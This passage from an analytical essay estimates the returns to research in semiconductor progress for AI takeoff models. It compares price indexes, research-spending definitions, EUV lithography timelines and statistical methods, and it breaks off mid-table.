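Intel and its critics could both have been right, because they made chips in very different quantities. Manufacturers print each chip design through its own set of patterned plates, called masks. Flamm cites estimates that a set cost $450,000 to $700,000 at 130 nanometres and $10 million to $18 million at 14 nanometres. A customer who orders 5,000 wafers at 14 nanometres pays $2,000 to $3,600 per wafer for the masks, plus roughly $6,000 to $10,000 for production. A customer who orders 100,000 wafers pays only $100 to $180 per wafer for the masks. Intel made 300 to 400 million processors a year, so its situation was clearly that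 of the larger customer.

AI chip companies now also sell in large volumes, so their costs may be lower than the complaints of the 2010s suggest. But the estimates in *Defying Moore* show transistor cost falling by only about 4% between 5 and 3 nanometres, so recent nodes have brought little progress when measured by cost alone.

### What a price index measures

Progress can be measured by how fast the price buyers pay for a fixed level of quality falls, rather than by manufacturing costs. Economists have studied prices in more detail for Intel's desktop processors than for almost any other chip.

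The simplest method, the matched-model index, follows the price of the same product from one period to the next. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics used it for its official index of microprocessor prices. It works if sellers cut the price of old chips when better ones arrive, because the cut reflects how much better the new chips are. Intel did this until the early 2000s and then largely stopped. According to *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017), Intel cut the price within four quarters for every chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001, but for only about 20% of those it introduced from 2010 to 2012.

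When list prices do not change, a matched-model index misses most progress. Adams and Sawyer (2024), in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, give the example of an Intel chip that sold for $182 from 2015. In 2017 Intel introduced its successor at the same price, with a base clock speed of 3.0 gigahertz instead of 2.7. The index would have shown no price decline, because neither chip's own price had changed.

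A hedonic index avoids this by comparing different chips and adjusting for quality with a regression. Byrne and colleagues estimated the following equation for each pair of adjacent years:

ln(price) = α + β · ln(performance) + δ · D

D is 0 in the first year and 1 in the second, so δ is the change in price for chips of equal performance. They measured performance by the SPEC benchmark score for running one program at a time. They used only the prices from a chip's first four quarters on sale, because they worried that Intel gave large customers unlisted discounts on older chips, or that few people bought those chips at the listed price.

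They also ran the regression with technical characteristics, such as clock speed and the number of cores, instead of the benchmark. The table gives their results as compound annual rates of price decline.

| Period | Official index | Benchmark performance | Technical characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2004 | 48% | 42% | 41% |
| 2004–2009 | 26% | 46% | 18% |
| 2009–2013 | 6% | 42% | 14% |

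Byrne and colleagues prefer the benchmark version and conclude that prices kept falling as fast as ever. That would mean r rose from 6.4 in 2000–2004 to about 10 in 2009–2013. The official index, which also covers laptop and server chips and other manufacturers' processors, implies that r fell from 7.7 to 1.1.

### The dispute over Intel's prices

Flamm reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the same price lists. His regressions cover 162 pairs of adjacent price lists between 1996 and 2014 and control for a dozen chip characteristics, including cores, memory, power use and architecture. Prices fell 50% a year from late 2001 to early 2004, but only 3.5% a year from late 2010 to mid-2014. These rates imply that r fell from 8.1 to 0.7.

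The two sides disagree about what counts as quality. Byrne and colleagues argue that buyers want performance and that clock speed and cores are only means to it. Once clock speeds levelled off, a regression on characteristics would show little improvement even though chips kept getting faster. Flamm replies that characteristics also affect what a chip costs to make, so leaving them out biases the result. In a market he simulated, the true price decline was $10, but a regression that controlled only for speed estimated it at $75.

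Flamm also disagrees with Byrne and colleagues about hidden discounts. Flamm compared Intel's list prices with online retail prices for 163 processors and found that the relationship between them did not change after 2006. Byrne and colleagues respond that retail prices provide no information about the deals that large computer makers get, and they cite a report that Intel paid Dell $4.3 billion in rebates between 2003 and 2007.

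Sawyer and So (2018), economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, tested the competing methods in *A new approach for quality-adjusting PPI microprocessors*. They reproduced the rapid price decline, getting 45% a year for 2009–2013. They then noted that three Intel chips with almost the same single-program score were priced at $117, $339 and $999. The more expensive chips had four and eight cores instead of two, which barely affects the score. When they switched to a benchmark that runs many tasks at once, the estimated decline fell to 30% a year. Adding seven characteristics and using both benchmarks reduced it to 9%.

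They then tried all 512 combinations of their nine controls. The average decline was 14% a year, and the 45% from the single benchmark was the largest. This does not settle which estimate is right, because a model can fit the prices of chips on sale at one time well and still mismeasure improvement over time. But it does show that the finding of no slowdown depends on one particular choice of controls.

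The coefficient β is another reason to doubt that choice as a guide to r. It was about 1 in the regressions up to 2003 and between 2 and 4 afterwards. Suppose a new chip is 20% faster than last year's and costs the same. Its quality-adjusted price has fallen by 17% if β is 1, and by 38% if β is 2.6, which is typical of the later years. Byrne and colleagues report that growth in performance slowed from 41% a year in 2000–2004 to 29% in 2004–2013. Their price index kept falling almost as fast because each percentage point of performance counted for more. That may be the right way to value a chip, but r in a takeoff model is based on performance per dollar.

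Flamm's estimate, by contrast, probably understates the fall in quality-adjusted prices. His regressions give each architecture its own price level, so when a new architecture offers more performance for the same money, that level absorbs the gain and the index does not fall. His results for 2010–2014 are therefore close to his matched-model index, which fell 2.3% a year.

The most plausible figures are in between. Sawyer and So used statistical tests to choose the controls for each quarter and found a decline of about 11% a year between 2009 and 2017. The Bureau adopted their method in 2018. Benchmark scores reported by Adams and Sawyer give a similar rate without a regression. The average score of Intel chips priced between $200 and $299 rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 in late 2019, or 11% a year. These figures give an r of about 2 for desktop processors, well below the 6 to 8 that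 the indexes imply for the early 2000s.

Some of that fall reflects changes in competition rather than in research. Flamm notes that Intel set out to raise its profit margins starting in 2010, when its rival AMD was weak. The late 1990s and early 2000s were also an unusually good period, with new nodes every two years and strong competition between the two firms.

Memory chip prices provide a check that is less open to dispute about quality, since buyers mostly pay for the number of bits. In a Korean export index that Flamm cites, computer memory prices fell 38% a year between 2005 and 2011, then rose 2% a year until 2016. This supports a real slowdown, though weaker competition may also have kept prices up, since three companies had come to control at least 80% of the market.

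### Margins and number formats in AI chips

The same problems affect FLOP per dollar during the AI boom. A chip that costs $3,500 to make sells for $10,000 if the seller's gross margin is 65% and for $14,000 if it is 75%. Nvidia's company-wide gross margin rose by about that much between its 2022 and 2025 financial years. If the change applied equally to its AI chips, it reduced the growth of FLOP per dollar by about 11 percentage points a year. At 5.4% input growth, that lowers the measured r by about 2, even though the research was just as productive. If competition later pushed margins back down, the measured r would rise, again without any change in research productivity.

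Margins could also account for most of the 5.9-fold advantage in performance per dollar that Google's TPU v6e has over Nvidia's H100 in Epoch AI's data. At a 75% margin, the H100 costs Nvidia a quarter of its selling price, so comparing the two chips at cost would reduce the TPU's advantage to about 1.5-fold.

Shortages can raise prices by more than research lowers them. Counterpoint Research's *US inflation numbers show impact of memory shortage on PC prices* attributes a recent rise in American computer prices to AI investment, which has left too few memory chips for other buyers. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Private fixed investment, chained price index* (2026) shows that the official price of computers and related equipment rose 5% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, to 8% above its 2017 average. Taken literally, this rise gives a negative r for the year, which would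 mean that research made computers worse.

Shorter number formats raise the measured r if every operation counts equally, whatever its number of bits. Nvidia halved the number of bits three times between 2012 and 2024, which adds 17% a year to the count, or about 3.2 to r. On Epoch AI's measure, which adjusts for the number of bits, the GB300 offers 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100. If 4-bit operations on the GB300 count the same as 8-bit operations on the H100, the figure is 4.6 times.

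Neither method is right for every user. A company whose model works just as well in 4 bits gets the full 4.6-fold gain, while one that has to train in 16 bits gets no benefit from the smaller format. An estimate of r based on recent FLOP per dollar is therefore meaningful only when reported with the number format and the source of the prices.

### The measures compared

The table uses Davidson's input growth rates for every measure, 8.5% for the earlier period and 5.4% for the later one, so r differs between measures only because output growth differs. Growth rates are continuously compounded, and price declines are counted as growth in what a dollar buys. Not every measure's periods split at 2008, and differences of a few tenths in r mean little.

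| Measure of progress | Earlier growth per year | Later growth per year | Earlier r | Later r | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, assumed steady | 35% | 35% | 4.1 | 6.5 | Up |
| Transistor density, later period 2012–2024 | 25% | 18% | 3.0 | 3.4 | Roughly level |
| Transistor density, later period 5 nm to 2 nm | 25% | 7% | 3.0 | 1.4 | Down |
| Computations per kilowatt-hour (Koomey) | 43% | 27% | 5.1 | 4.9 | Roughly level |
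| Cost per transistor, Intel's 2012 figures | 34% | 20% | 4.0 | 3.7 | Roughly level |
| Cost per transistor, Intel's 2015 figures | 18% | 15% | 2.2 | 2.7 | Slightly up |
| Intel desktop prices (Byrne and colleagues) | 54% | 54% | 6.4 | 10.1 | Up |
| Microprocessor prices, official index | 65% | 6% | 7.7 | 1.1 | Down |
| Intel desktop prices (Flamm) | 69% | 4% | 8.1 | 0.7 | Down |
| Single-processor speed | 42% | 9% | 4.9 | 1.6 | Down |
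| FLOP per dollar (Davidson) | 61% | 23% | 7.1 | 4.3 | Down |

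## What counts as research, and when it pays off: EUV lithography

The comparison of output measures used Davidson's growth rates for research input throughout. Those rates also depend on which firms an analyst counts, how they adjust for inflation and whether they allow time for research to reach products. Different choices will give a different r for the same chips.

### Which research to count

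In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues used patents to judge how much of each firm's research was relevant to Moore's law. They calculated the share of each firm's US patents that fell in the international class for semiconductors, H01L. For their narrow count, they multiplied every firm's research spending by that share. For their broad count, they included all the research spending of chip companies such as Intel and applied the patent share only to conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba. In some versions, they also halved the spending of conglomerates and of newer firms that make other kinds of chips, such as memory.

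The table shows how fast research effort grew between 1971 and 2014 under each way of counting it. The last column is the growth rate of transistor counts, 35%, divided by the growth rate of research.

| Research counted | Increase, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Narrow, some firms halved | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.3 |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
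| Broad, some firms halved | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The industry-wide counts give an r between 4.6 and 7.3. That range is about as wide as the gap between Davidson's two eras, even though every row covers the same chips and period.

The patent weights substantially affect Davidson's estimates. In 1970, 75% of Intel's patents were in the semiconductor class, H01L, but by 2010 only 8% were, so the narrow count leaves out more than nine-tenths of Intel's research in that year. H01L covers semiconductor devices and how to make them, so much of the omitted work was probably processor design. Leaving that work out is reasonable when the output is the number of transistors on a chip, but harder to justify for FLOP per dollar, which has depended heavily on design. Davidson nevertheless used a narrow series for FLOP per dollar. The baseline appears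 to be the broad count without any halving. If baseline research has outgrown narrow research since 2006 by the same proportion as in the table, Davidson's r for GPUs falls from 5.2 to about 3.7.

Whether to count research by the companies that make chip-manufacturing equipment also depends on which output is measured. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) discuss this in the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, where they measure the chip industry's total factor productivity, or output per unit of all its inputs combined. Toolmakers' research should count only if they charge chipmakers less than the full value of a better machine, because otherwise the improvement does not raise chipmakers' productivity. Bloom and colleagues tried both including and excluding this research. They found a β of about 0.3 for this measure, which implies an r of roughly 3.3.

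The case for including toolmakers is stronger for FLOP per dollar, because buyers benefit from cheaper computing whichever company did the research. But the same reasoning could justify adding optics, chemistry and design software. Erdil and colleagues recall that Bloom and colleagues gave up on a similar case, the falling price of light, because it depended on research into electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they could not construct a series covering all of that research.

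Davidson's takeoff model assumes that about $80 billion was spent on chip research in 2022. According to his *Takeoff speeds report*, a wider definition covering computing and electronics would come to around $400 billion, while research aimed at AI chips was perhaps a few billion. He thinks the narrow definition is more relevant over a few years, when engineers can adapt existing manufacturing processes to AI. Over longer periods, progress may require entirely new kinds of computing, so the wider definition becomes more relevant.

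### Nvidia's research on its own

Nvidia's research spending grew 14% a year between 2005 and 2021, according to Davidson. GPU performance per dollar grew 28% a year over almost the same period. Dividing the second growth rate by the first gives an r of 2.0, less than half of Davidson's 5.2.

Even 2.0 is probably too high for this definition, because r refers to accumulated research. Nvidia was founded in 1993, so its total in 2005 covered only twelve years of spending and almost certainly grew faster than 14% a year afterwards. Erdil and colleagues warn that narrow measures of a new field often grow much faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base.

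The calculation also leaves out research by the companies that Nvidia depends on. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips using machines from ASML and other toolmakers, and companies such as SK Hynix supply the memory. Nvidia helps to pay for their research through the prices of wafers and memory, but that money isn't part of its research budget. Their research therefore contributes to the 28% growth in output but isn't counted in the 14% growth in input.

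A single company's research budget can be misleading, as AMD and Intel show. Nintil, a blog that reworked Bloom and colleagues' data in 2020, found that Intel's research spending rose 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while AMD's rose only 2.4-fold. Yet AMD's processors improved about sixfold on one benchmark between 2016 and 2020, while Intel's improved 1.5-fold. Nintil concludes that AMD achieved much more per dollar. But AMD had sold its factories in 2009, and by 2020 TSMC was making AMD's best processors, so an r based on AMD's budget would credit AMD's engineers with TSMC's research.

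A rough compromise is to weight each group's input growth by its share of the gains. If Nvidia's research and the wider industry's research each produced half of the improvement in GPUs, input grew 9.7% a year and r was 2.9. Dally attributes only 13% of Nvidia's doublings to manufacturing. With those weights, input grew 12.9% a year and r was 2.2. Both estimates assume that Nvidia did all the relevant design research, although universities and rival firms did some of it.

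Research budgets have grown quickly during the AI boom. Nvidia spent about $4 billion on research in 2021, by Davidson's figure, and about $18.5 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026. TSMC spent roughly $8 billion in 2025 and ASML about €4.7 billion. Nvidia's spending grew about 26% a year after inflation. Performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 40% a year since 2023, so r is now about 1.5 when counting only Nvidia's research, not far above the self-acceleration threshold.

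The same boom changes r much less for the whole industry. If all chip research had grown 20% a year for the three years from 2023, accumulated research would have grown only about 6.7% a year, because three years of spending is small compared with the total from the previous five decades. Dividing 40% by 6.7% gives an r of 6.0. Using one company instead of the whole industry therefore changes the recent r by a factor of four, far more than r differs between Davidson's eras.

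Budgets may also miss some of the work that AI tools now do. Google has used AlphaChip, a machine-learning system, to arrange the components of several generations of its TPUs, and chip designers use language models to write and check circuit descriptions. If a $1 million tool does work that would have taken $10 million worth of engineers' time, the budget records a tenth of the research input. An analyst who relies on budgets would then underestimate how fast input grew and overestimate r. This probably has little effect on estimates up to 2022, but it will matter more as AI does a larger share of chip design.

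### Wages, prices and the quality of researchers

Comparing research spending across decades requires adjusting it for inflation. Bloom and colleagues adjust it using graduate wages, while Davidson uses general prices. Graduate wages have risen faster, so using them gives slower growth in research input and a higher r.

By Nintil's figures, combined research spending by TSMC and the toolmakers rose 15.6-fold between 1995 and 2015. Over the same period, graduate wages rose 92% and prices 55.5%. Research therefore rose 8.1-fold (10.5% a year) when adjusted for wages and 10-fold (11.5% a year) when adjusted for prices. (Nintil reports a price-adjusted rise of 8.3-fold, but it divided by 1.8 instead of the 1.555 implied by its own inflation rate.) If transistor counts grew 35% a year, r was 3.3 with the wage adjustment and 3.0 with the price adjustment.

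A difference of one percentage point in input growth changes r more when input grows slowly. Reducing Davidson's 5.4% to 4.4% would raise his r for GPUs from 5.2 to 6.4.

The better adjustment depends on what the money buys. Adjusting by wages makes sense if research is mainly labor, but chip research also needs test wafers, measuring instruments and lithography machines. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) studied American research between 1968 and 2019, measuring output by patent applications. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and research equipment at 0.7 to 0.8. A value below 1 means that one is a poor substitute for the other, so adding researchers without adding equipment brings smaller and smaller gains. They argue that research has been short of equipment, not that ideas have become harder to find. Their data cover the whole American economy, but chip research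 probably depends on equipment at least as much.

A count of researchers also treats a person hired in 1971 and one hired in 2014 as equally able. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) argues that the average ability of American researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017. The share of the workforce in research roughly tripled over that period. If the most able people were already in research, each expansion brought in people who were less able on average.

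Ability is hard to observe, so Ekerdt and Wu inferred it from earnings. They built a model in which people decide whether to go to college and then whether to do research, and fitted it to survey and census data. People who left research for other graduate jobs had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests the people closest to leaving had below-average ability. Most of the estimated decline in researchers' average ability came from the expansion of college education. The share of graduates who became researchers fell, which slightly raised average ability.

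Patent records provide some support. In an appendix updated in July 2026, Ekerdt and Wu compared inventors by the decade of their first patent, counting only patents from their first ten years. Inventors who started in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after controlling for the year of the patent. The gap hardly changed after also controlling for the field of technology and the number of co-authors. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that less experience could explain some of the gap, especially if new inventors now have more to learn before they can contribute.

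A 49% fall over 57 years is 1.2% a year. Subtracting that from the 6.8% growth in Bloom and colleagues' baseline would raise r from 5.1 to 6.2. Bloom and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, since their measure already gives less weight to lower-paid researchers. But they concede that the average graduate's ability may have fallen too, which would mean the wage they divide by rose too slowly. When they added one percentage point a year to wage growth, research effort grew 5.8% a year, which gives an r of 6.0.

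The correction may be too large for chip research, because the largest chip companies pay well and can choose among applicants from many countries. It also accounts for little of the fall in r. If ability declined at the same rate throughout, the correction raises Davidson's r from 7.1 to 8.4 for the years before 2008 and from 4.3 to 5.5 for the decade after, so most of the gap remains.

### How an EUV machine prints a chip

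Extreme ultraviolet lithography is a good test of how long research takes to pay off, because chipmakers funded it for decades before they could use it in production. A lithography machine shines light onto a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip. Its optics then project a smaller image of the pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. The finest detail it can print in one exposure is approximately

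smallest detail = k × wavelength / NA

The numerical aperture, NA, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k depends on the rest of the process and cannot fall below 0.25. The best machines that use 193-nanometre light have an NA of 1.35 and can print lines about 38 nanometres wide. To print finer patterns, chipmakers exposed the same layer several times through different masks, and each extra exposure added cost and another chance for error. The first production EUV machines had an NA of only 0.33, but their 13.5-nanometre light let them print lines about 13 nanometres wide in one exposure.

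No lamp or conventional laser produces enough light at that wavelength, so ASML's machines make it from tin. A generator fires about 50,000 droplets of molten tin, each about 25 micrometres across, through a vacuum chamber every second. A laser pulse flattens each droplet, then a stronger pulse turns it into a hot plasma that emits EUV light. A curved mirror collects the light and directs it into the rest of the machine.

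Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine operates in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The mask is also a mirror. Ordinary polished surfaces would absorb most of the light too, so the mirrors have dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick. The manufacturer chooses the thickness so that the weak reflections from successive layers reinforce one another.

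Even these mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light, so less than 3% is left after ten reflections. The light source therefore has to be very powerful, and for years it was the main obstacle. In the early 2010s, sources delivered around 10 watts. Chipmakers needed about 250 watts to process more than 100 wafers an hour, and ASML demonstrated a source that powerful in 2017.

### From the first images to volume production

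More than thirty years passed between the first EUV images and the first chips in volume production.

| Date | Event | Reported funding |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Hiroo Kinoshita's team at the Japanese company NTT reports the first projected images | – |
| 1997 | Intel, AMD and Motorola form a consortium, EUV LLC, to fund work at three US national laboratories | About $250 million |
| 2001 | The laboratories complete a full-scale prototype | Part of the same programme |
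| 2006 | ASML ships demonstration machines to research centres in Belgium and New York | – |
| 2012 | Intel, TSMC and Samsung agree to help fund ASML's research on EUV and larger wafers | About €1.4 billion over five years |
| 2019 | TSMC and Samsung make chips with EUV in volume | More than €6 billion by ASML over 17 years |

Adding the funding figures together could count some money twice, because ASML's total may include money from its customers. The figures also leave out much of what chipmakers, mirror makers and suppliers of light-sensitive materials spent. Members of the 1997 consortium had hoped to use EUV in production by the mid-2000s, so well over half of the wait after 1997 was unplanned.

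Much of this spending falls outside the usual industry totals. Semiconductor Digest, a trade magazine, reports research totals for chipmakers, chip designers and contract manufacturers. These totals leave out equipment makers, universities, government laboratories and consortia, which did most of the early work on EUV. An analyst who uses such totals would count the benefits of EUV in output but miss much of its cost.

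Consortia also make it hard to separate chipmakers' research from toolmakers' research. SEMATECH, an American research consortium founded in 1987, increasingly worked on equipment and materials that its members bought from suppliers, according to the National Academies' *SEMATECH Revisited*. Chipmakers were therefore paying for toolmakers' research. There was also some evidence that firms outside the consortium benefited from its announcements, so even a complete record of one firm's spending would not show all the research that firm used.

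High-NA, the next version of EUV, is repeating the pattern. It raises the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, so a machine can print lines about 8 nanometres wide. Each machine costs roughly $380 million. In 2016, ASML agreed to put about €760 million into the optics business of Zeiss, its mirror supplier, largely for High-NA. Intel became the first chipmaker to assemble a High-NA machine at its own site in 2024, and SK Hynix installed one for memory chips in 2025. At the start of 2026, chipmakers were still preparing High-NA for volume production, and TSMC planned not to use it for its next two generations.

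High-NA also has a drawback for AI chips, because its optics halve the area a machine can print in one exposure, from 858 to 429 square millimetres. A chip the size of Nvidia's H100, which measures 814 square millimetres, would need two exposures joined precisely. Designers could avoid this by connecting smaller dies in one package, but then part of the return on High-NA research would depend on packaging research.

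### What the delay does to r

Most of the spending on EUV came before 2019, and nearly all of the benefits came afterwards. Nvidia's main AI chip of 2020, the A100, used a 7-nanometre process without EUV. The H100 of 2022 was the company's first data-centre GPU made with EUV. Davidson's GPU data end in 2022, so they include decades of EUV research but almost none of its results. This makes r look lower than it is for 2008–2018 and for the GPU period.

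Leaving out research that had not yet paid off has little effect on r. Davidson's accumulated research grew 72% between 2008 and 2018. If 5% of the decade's research went to EUV and other projects that paid off only later, leaving it out reduces input growth from 5.4% to 5.2% a year and raises r from 4.3 to 4.4. The true share for EUV was probably smaller, since ASML's €6 billion was spread over 17 years and the whole industry spent about $70 billion in 2021 alone. r for 2008–2018 would return to 7.1 only if about 46% of the decade's research had gone to technologies that had not yet paid off.

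Earlier decades had unfinished projects too. Researchers at Berkeley developed the FinFET, a transistor with a raised channel, in the late 1990s, but Intel didn't put it into production until 2011. That research was funded before 2008, but its benefits came later. Correcting only for EUV would therefore exaggerate the returns after 2008.

A more consistent approach is to lag all research, comparing output in each period with the research accumulated several years earlier. Bloom and colleagues use a five-year lag when they estimate research productivity from the chip industry's total factor productivity. A similar lag may fit EUV despite its long development, because most of the money was spent late. If ASML's spending rose 15% a year over its 17 years of development, the average euro was spent only about five years before volume production.

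The effect of a lag depends on how research spending grew. In Soft Machines' plot, spending grew rapidly until around 2000. A simple path that grows 9% a year until 2000 and 3% afterwards gives 8.7% for 1970–2008 and 5.5% for 2008–2018, which comes close to Davidson's input figures. The table applies different lags to that path and keeps Davidson's output figures.

| Lag | r, 1970–2008 | r, 2008–2018 | r, GPUs 2006–2022 |
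|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| 5 years | 6.8 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 10 years | 6.8 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

A lag lowers r in both eras because it matches each period's output with research from earlier years, when input was growing faster. It lowers the later values more, since a ten-year lag matches the chips of 2008–2018 with research from 1998–2008, which includes the end of the rapid expansion. The values before 2008 change little because, on this path, research had been growing at a steady rate for most of the period.

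Allowing for EUV raises r for 2008–2018 by about 0.1, but assuming that research takes five years to reach products lowers it by about 0.6. This lag also widens the gap between the eras, which makes it harder to argue that returns stayed constant.

Allowing for a lag between research and its payoff raises r for the most recent chips. Research budgets have grown much faster since 2021, but chips sold between 2023 and 2025 relied largely on research from before that increase. On the same simple path, accumulated research five years earlier was growing about 4.8% a year. Dividing the 40% growth in performance per dollar by that rate gives an r of about 8, compared with 6.0 if the whole industry's research had grown 20% a year and paid off immediately.

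## Whether the data can tell a constant from a break

In Davidson's figures, r falls from 7.1 before 2008 to 4.3 afterwards. Using a different research series or time lag can change either value by a point or more. Even with the right series and lag, data errors or the estimation method could account for the fall. Chip prices and performance also changed pace at other times, so a fall in r may not have begun when Dennard scaling ended.

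### Four ways to estimate r

The survey by Erdil and colleagues compares four methods of fitting the Jones equation to data. The equation's three unknowns are λ, β and the constant θ.

The growth ratio, which Davidson used, is the simplest. An analyst needs only two averages, but the result comes without a margin of error.

A log-linear regression uses year-by-year data. Taking logarithms of both sides of the Jones equation gives

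ln(growth rate of A) = ln θ − β · ln A + λ · ln I

so an ordinary regression can estimate β and λ separately. The method fails if the technology stands still or gets worse in any year, because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. It also works poorly if research and technology grow in step. In Bloom and colleagues' data for the American economy, the correlation between the two is 0.974. As a result, 67 yearly values say no more about the separate exponents than about three would if the series were unrelated. Chip research and transistor counts both grew steadily for decades, so they probably have the same problem.

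To estimate the Jones equation by maximum likelihood, an analyst adds random variation to it and finds the parameter values that make the observed history most probable. The random variation allows for bad years and sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish's developers added a neural network. But the method requires a lot of data, and the estimates change substantially with the kind of randomness the analyst assumes.

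Bayesian estimation can work with very little data. The analyst starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and narrows it with whatever data exist. Erdil and colleagues started with a 90% range for r of 0.03 to 37.5, then updated it on one average growth rate for each of four kinds of software.

| Software | Growth ratio | Bayesian median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
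| Reinforcement learning | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

None of these cases involves chips, but Davidson's r for 2008–2018 also comes from a single growth rate. Computer vision has the narrowest range in the table relative to its median. If the chip estimate were as uncertain as the one for computer vision, its 90% range would be about 2.5 to 7.2, which just includes the earlier value of 7.1.

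### Steady growth and the years around 2005

The growth ratio is exact when research and technology both grow at constant rates. Erdil and colleagues show that it also works well if research input never falls and λ is large. It can be misleading when λ is small, as with Stockfish, for which they estimated a λ of about 0.4.

The fall in r from 7.1 to 4.3 appears only when r is calculated from accumulated spending. With annual spending, r barely changes. According to Davidson, annual spending once grew about 10% a year and later about 4%. Dividing the growth of FLOP per dollar by those rates gives an r of 6.1 before 2008 and 5.8 afterwards. The two measures would give the same r if chip research had been on a steady path around 2005, because annual and accumulated spending would then have grown at the same rate, but it was not.

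Accumulated spending is the better choice if λ is 1, because the level of technology then depends on the total research done. When the growth of annual spending drops from 10% to 4%, the growth of accumulated spending takes about eight years to fall halfway, to 7%. Progress slows just as gradually, so dividing by the growth of annual spending overstates r in the meantime.

A lower λ would make the fall in r larger. On the simple spending path used to test time lags, where spending grows 9% a year until 2000 and 3% afterwards, r falls from 7.0 to 4.2 if λ is 1 and from 6.9 to 3.4 if λ is 0.5. Growth in effective research slows less when λ is lower, so more of the slowdown in chips has to come from lower returns.

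Davidson's long series also has only three observations, FLOP per dollar in 1970, 2008 and 2018, which give two growth rates. Even without random variation, an analyst needs three growth rates to determine three unknowns.

If λ is fixed at 1, the full Jones equation fits both of Davidson's growth rates exactly with a single r of about 4.1. This is possible because the equation, unlike the growth ratio, does not require research before 1970 to have already yielded returns at the same rate. In this fit, chips start from a very low level and catch up quickly, so FLOP per dollar grows 114% a year in the 1970s and 42% a year from 1980 to 2008.

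That history is implausible. Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, reports that memory prices fell 40% a year between 1975 and 1985, which means the amount of memory a dollar bought grew at a continuous rate of 52% a year. But Davidson's three values cannot rule that history out, though a reliable value for 1980 on the same basis probably could.

### Whether research spending predicts progress

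If λ is 0, research has no effect on the pace of progress. Erdil and colleagues argue that before anyone relies on a research series for predictions, a model that uses the series should at least fit the data better than a model with λ = 0, a test that many series fail.

Including research improves the fit for Bloom and colleagues' series for the American economy, but an improvement that large would occur by chance about 13% of the time if research had no effect. If λ is assumed to be positive, the estimate of r still looks precise, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06. A small standard error on r is therefore not evidence that the research series is the right one.

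Stockfish passed the test, with a 0.4% probability that the improvement was due to chance. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to the first 80% of the chess data and used it to predict the rest. Including research made the later data about 16 times as probable, which they consider only a slight advantage.

They did not run these tests on chips, although they think similar doubts apply to the other fields that Bloom and colleagues studied. We have good engineering reasons to believe that λ is above zero for chips, since EUV machines would not exist without decades of research. The tests matter more for choosing between research series. If the data can barely show that spending matters, they are unlikely to show whether a broad or a narrow count of spending is correct.

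Research spending and progress can also affect each other, because companies may spend more on research when a field looks promising. Economists usually deal with this by finding something that affects progress only by changing research spending. Erdil and colleagues could not find anything suitable for Stockfish.

Data on individual companies vary more than industry totals and can lead to a different conclusion. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) used US Census Bureau records on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 and found that the returns to research rose sharply. It concluded that ideas are not getting harder to find. This result covers manufacturing as a whole, so it does not give a value of r for chips.

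### How large an error would remove the fall

The effect of an error in FLOP per dollar at the start or end of a period is

change in r = doublings of error / doublings of cumulative input

Cumulative input doubled 4.7 times over 1970–2008 but only 0.78 times over 2008–2018. A factor-of-two error therefore changes r by 0.2 in the earlier period and by about 1.3 in the later one.

Raising the later r to 7.1 would take a much larger error. FLOP per dollar would need to have improved about 46-fold between 2008 and 2018 instead of tenfold, so the tenfold figure would be too low by a factor of about 4.6. If the error was in the 2008 value, a factor of slightly less than four would be enough to make the two values of r equal at about 6.7, because correcting it would raise the later r and lower the earlier one.

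A single error that large is unlikely, but smaller errors in all three values could combine. If each value is typically off by a factor of two, the fall of 2.8 in r is only about 1.4 standard errors, and statisticians usually want at least two. If the typical error is a factor of 1.5, the fall is 2.4 standard errors. Davidson's three values are convincing evidence of a fall only if each is typically accurate to within a factor of about 1.6, and chips on sale at the same time can differ by more than that.

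This calculation treats the research figures as exact. If they are wrong, r could have stayed at 7.1, but only if cumulative input grew 3.2% a year after 2008 rather than 5.4%.

Longer periods reduce the problem, but slowly. With a typical error of a factor of two at each end and input growing 5.4% a year, distinguishing an r of 4.3 from one of 7.1 would take about 13 years of data, and distinguishing 4.3 from 5.2 would take about 40. Averaging many comparable chips from each year would shorten both times.

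### Four rival models

At least four models could describe the record.

- **Constant r.** Returns have stayed at about 5.2, and the higher value before 2008 reflects errors in the data.
- **A break at 2005.** r was about 7.4 until 2005 and has been 4.3 since. The earlier value is above 7.1 because Davidson's first period includes three years after the break.
- **A steady fall.** r declines by the same amount with every doubling of FLOP per dollar. To match Davidson's figures, it has to fall from 10.6 in 1970 to 4.0 in 2018.
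- **A separate r for each technology.** Single processors, GPUs and other kinds of chips each have their own returns, and the average changes as the industry moves between them.

The table shows what each model predicts for 2018–2026 if cumulative input keeps growing 5.4% a year.

| Model | r | Growth in FLOP per dollar per year | Improvement over eight years |
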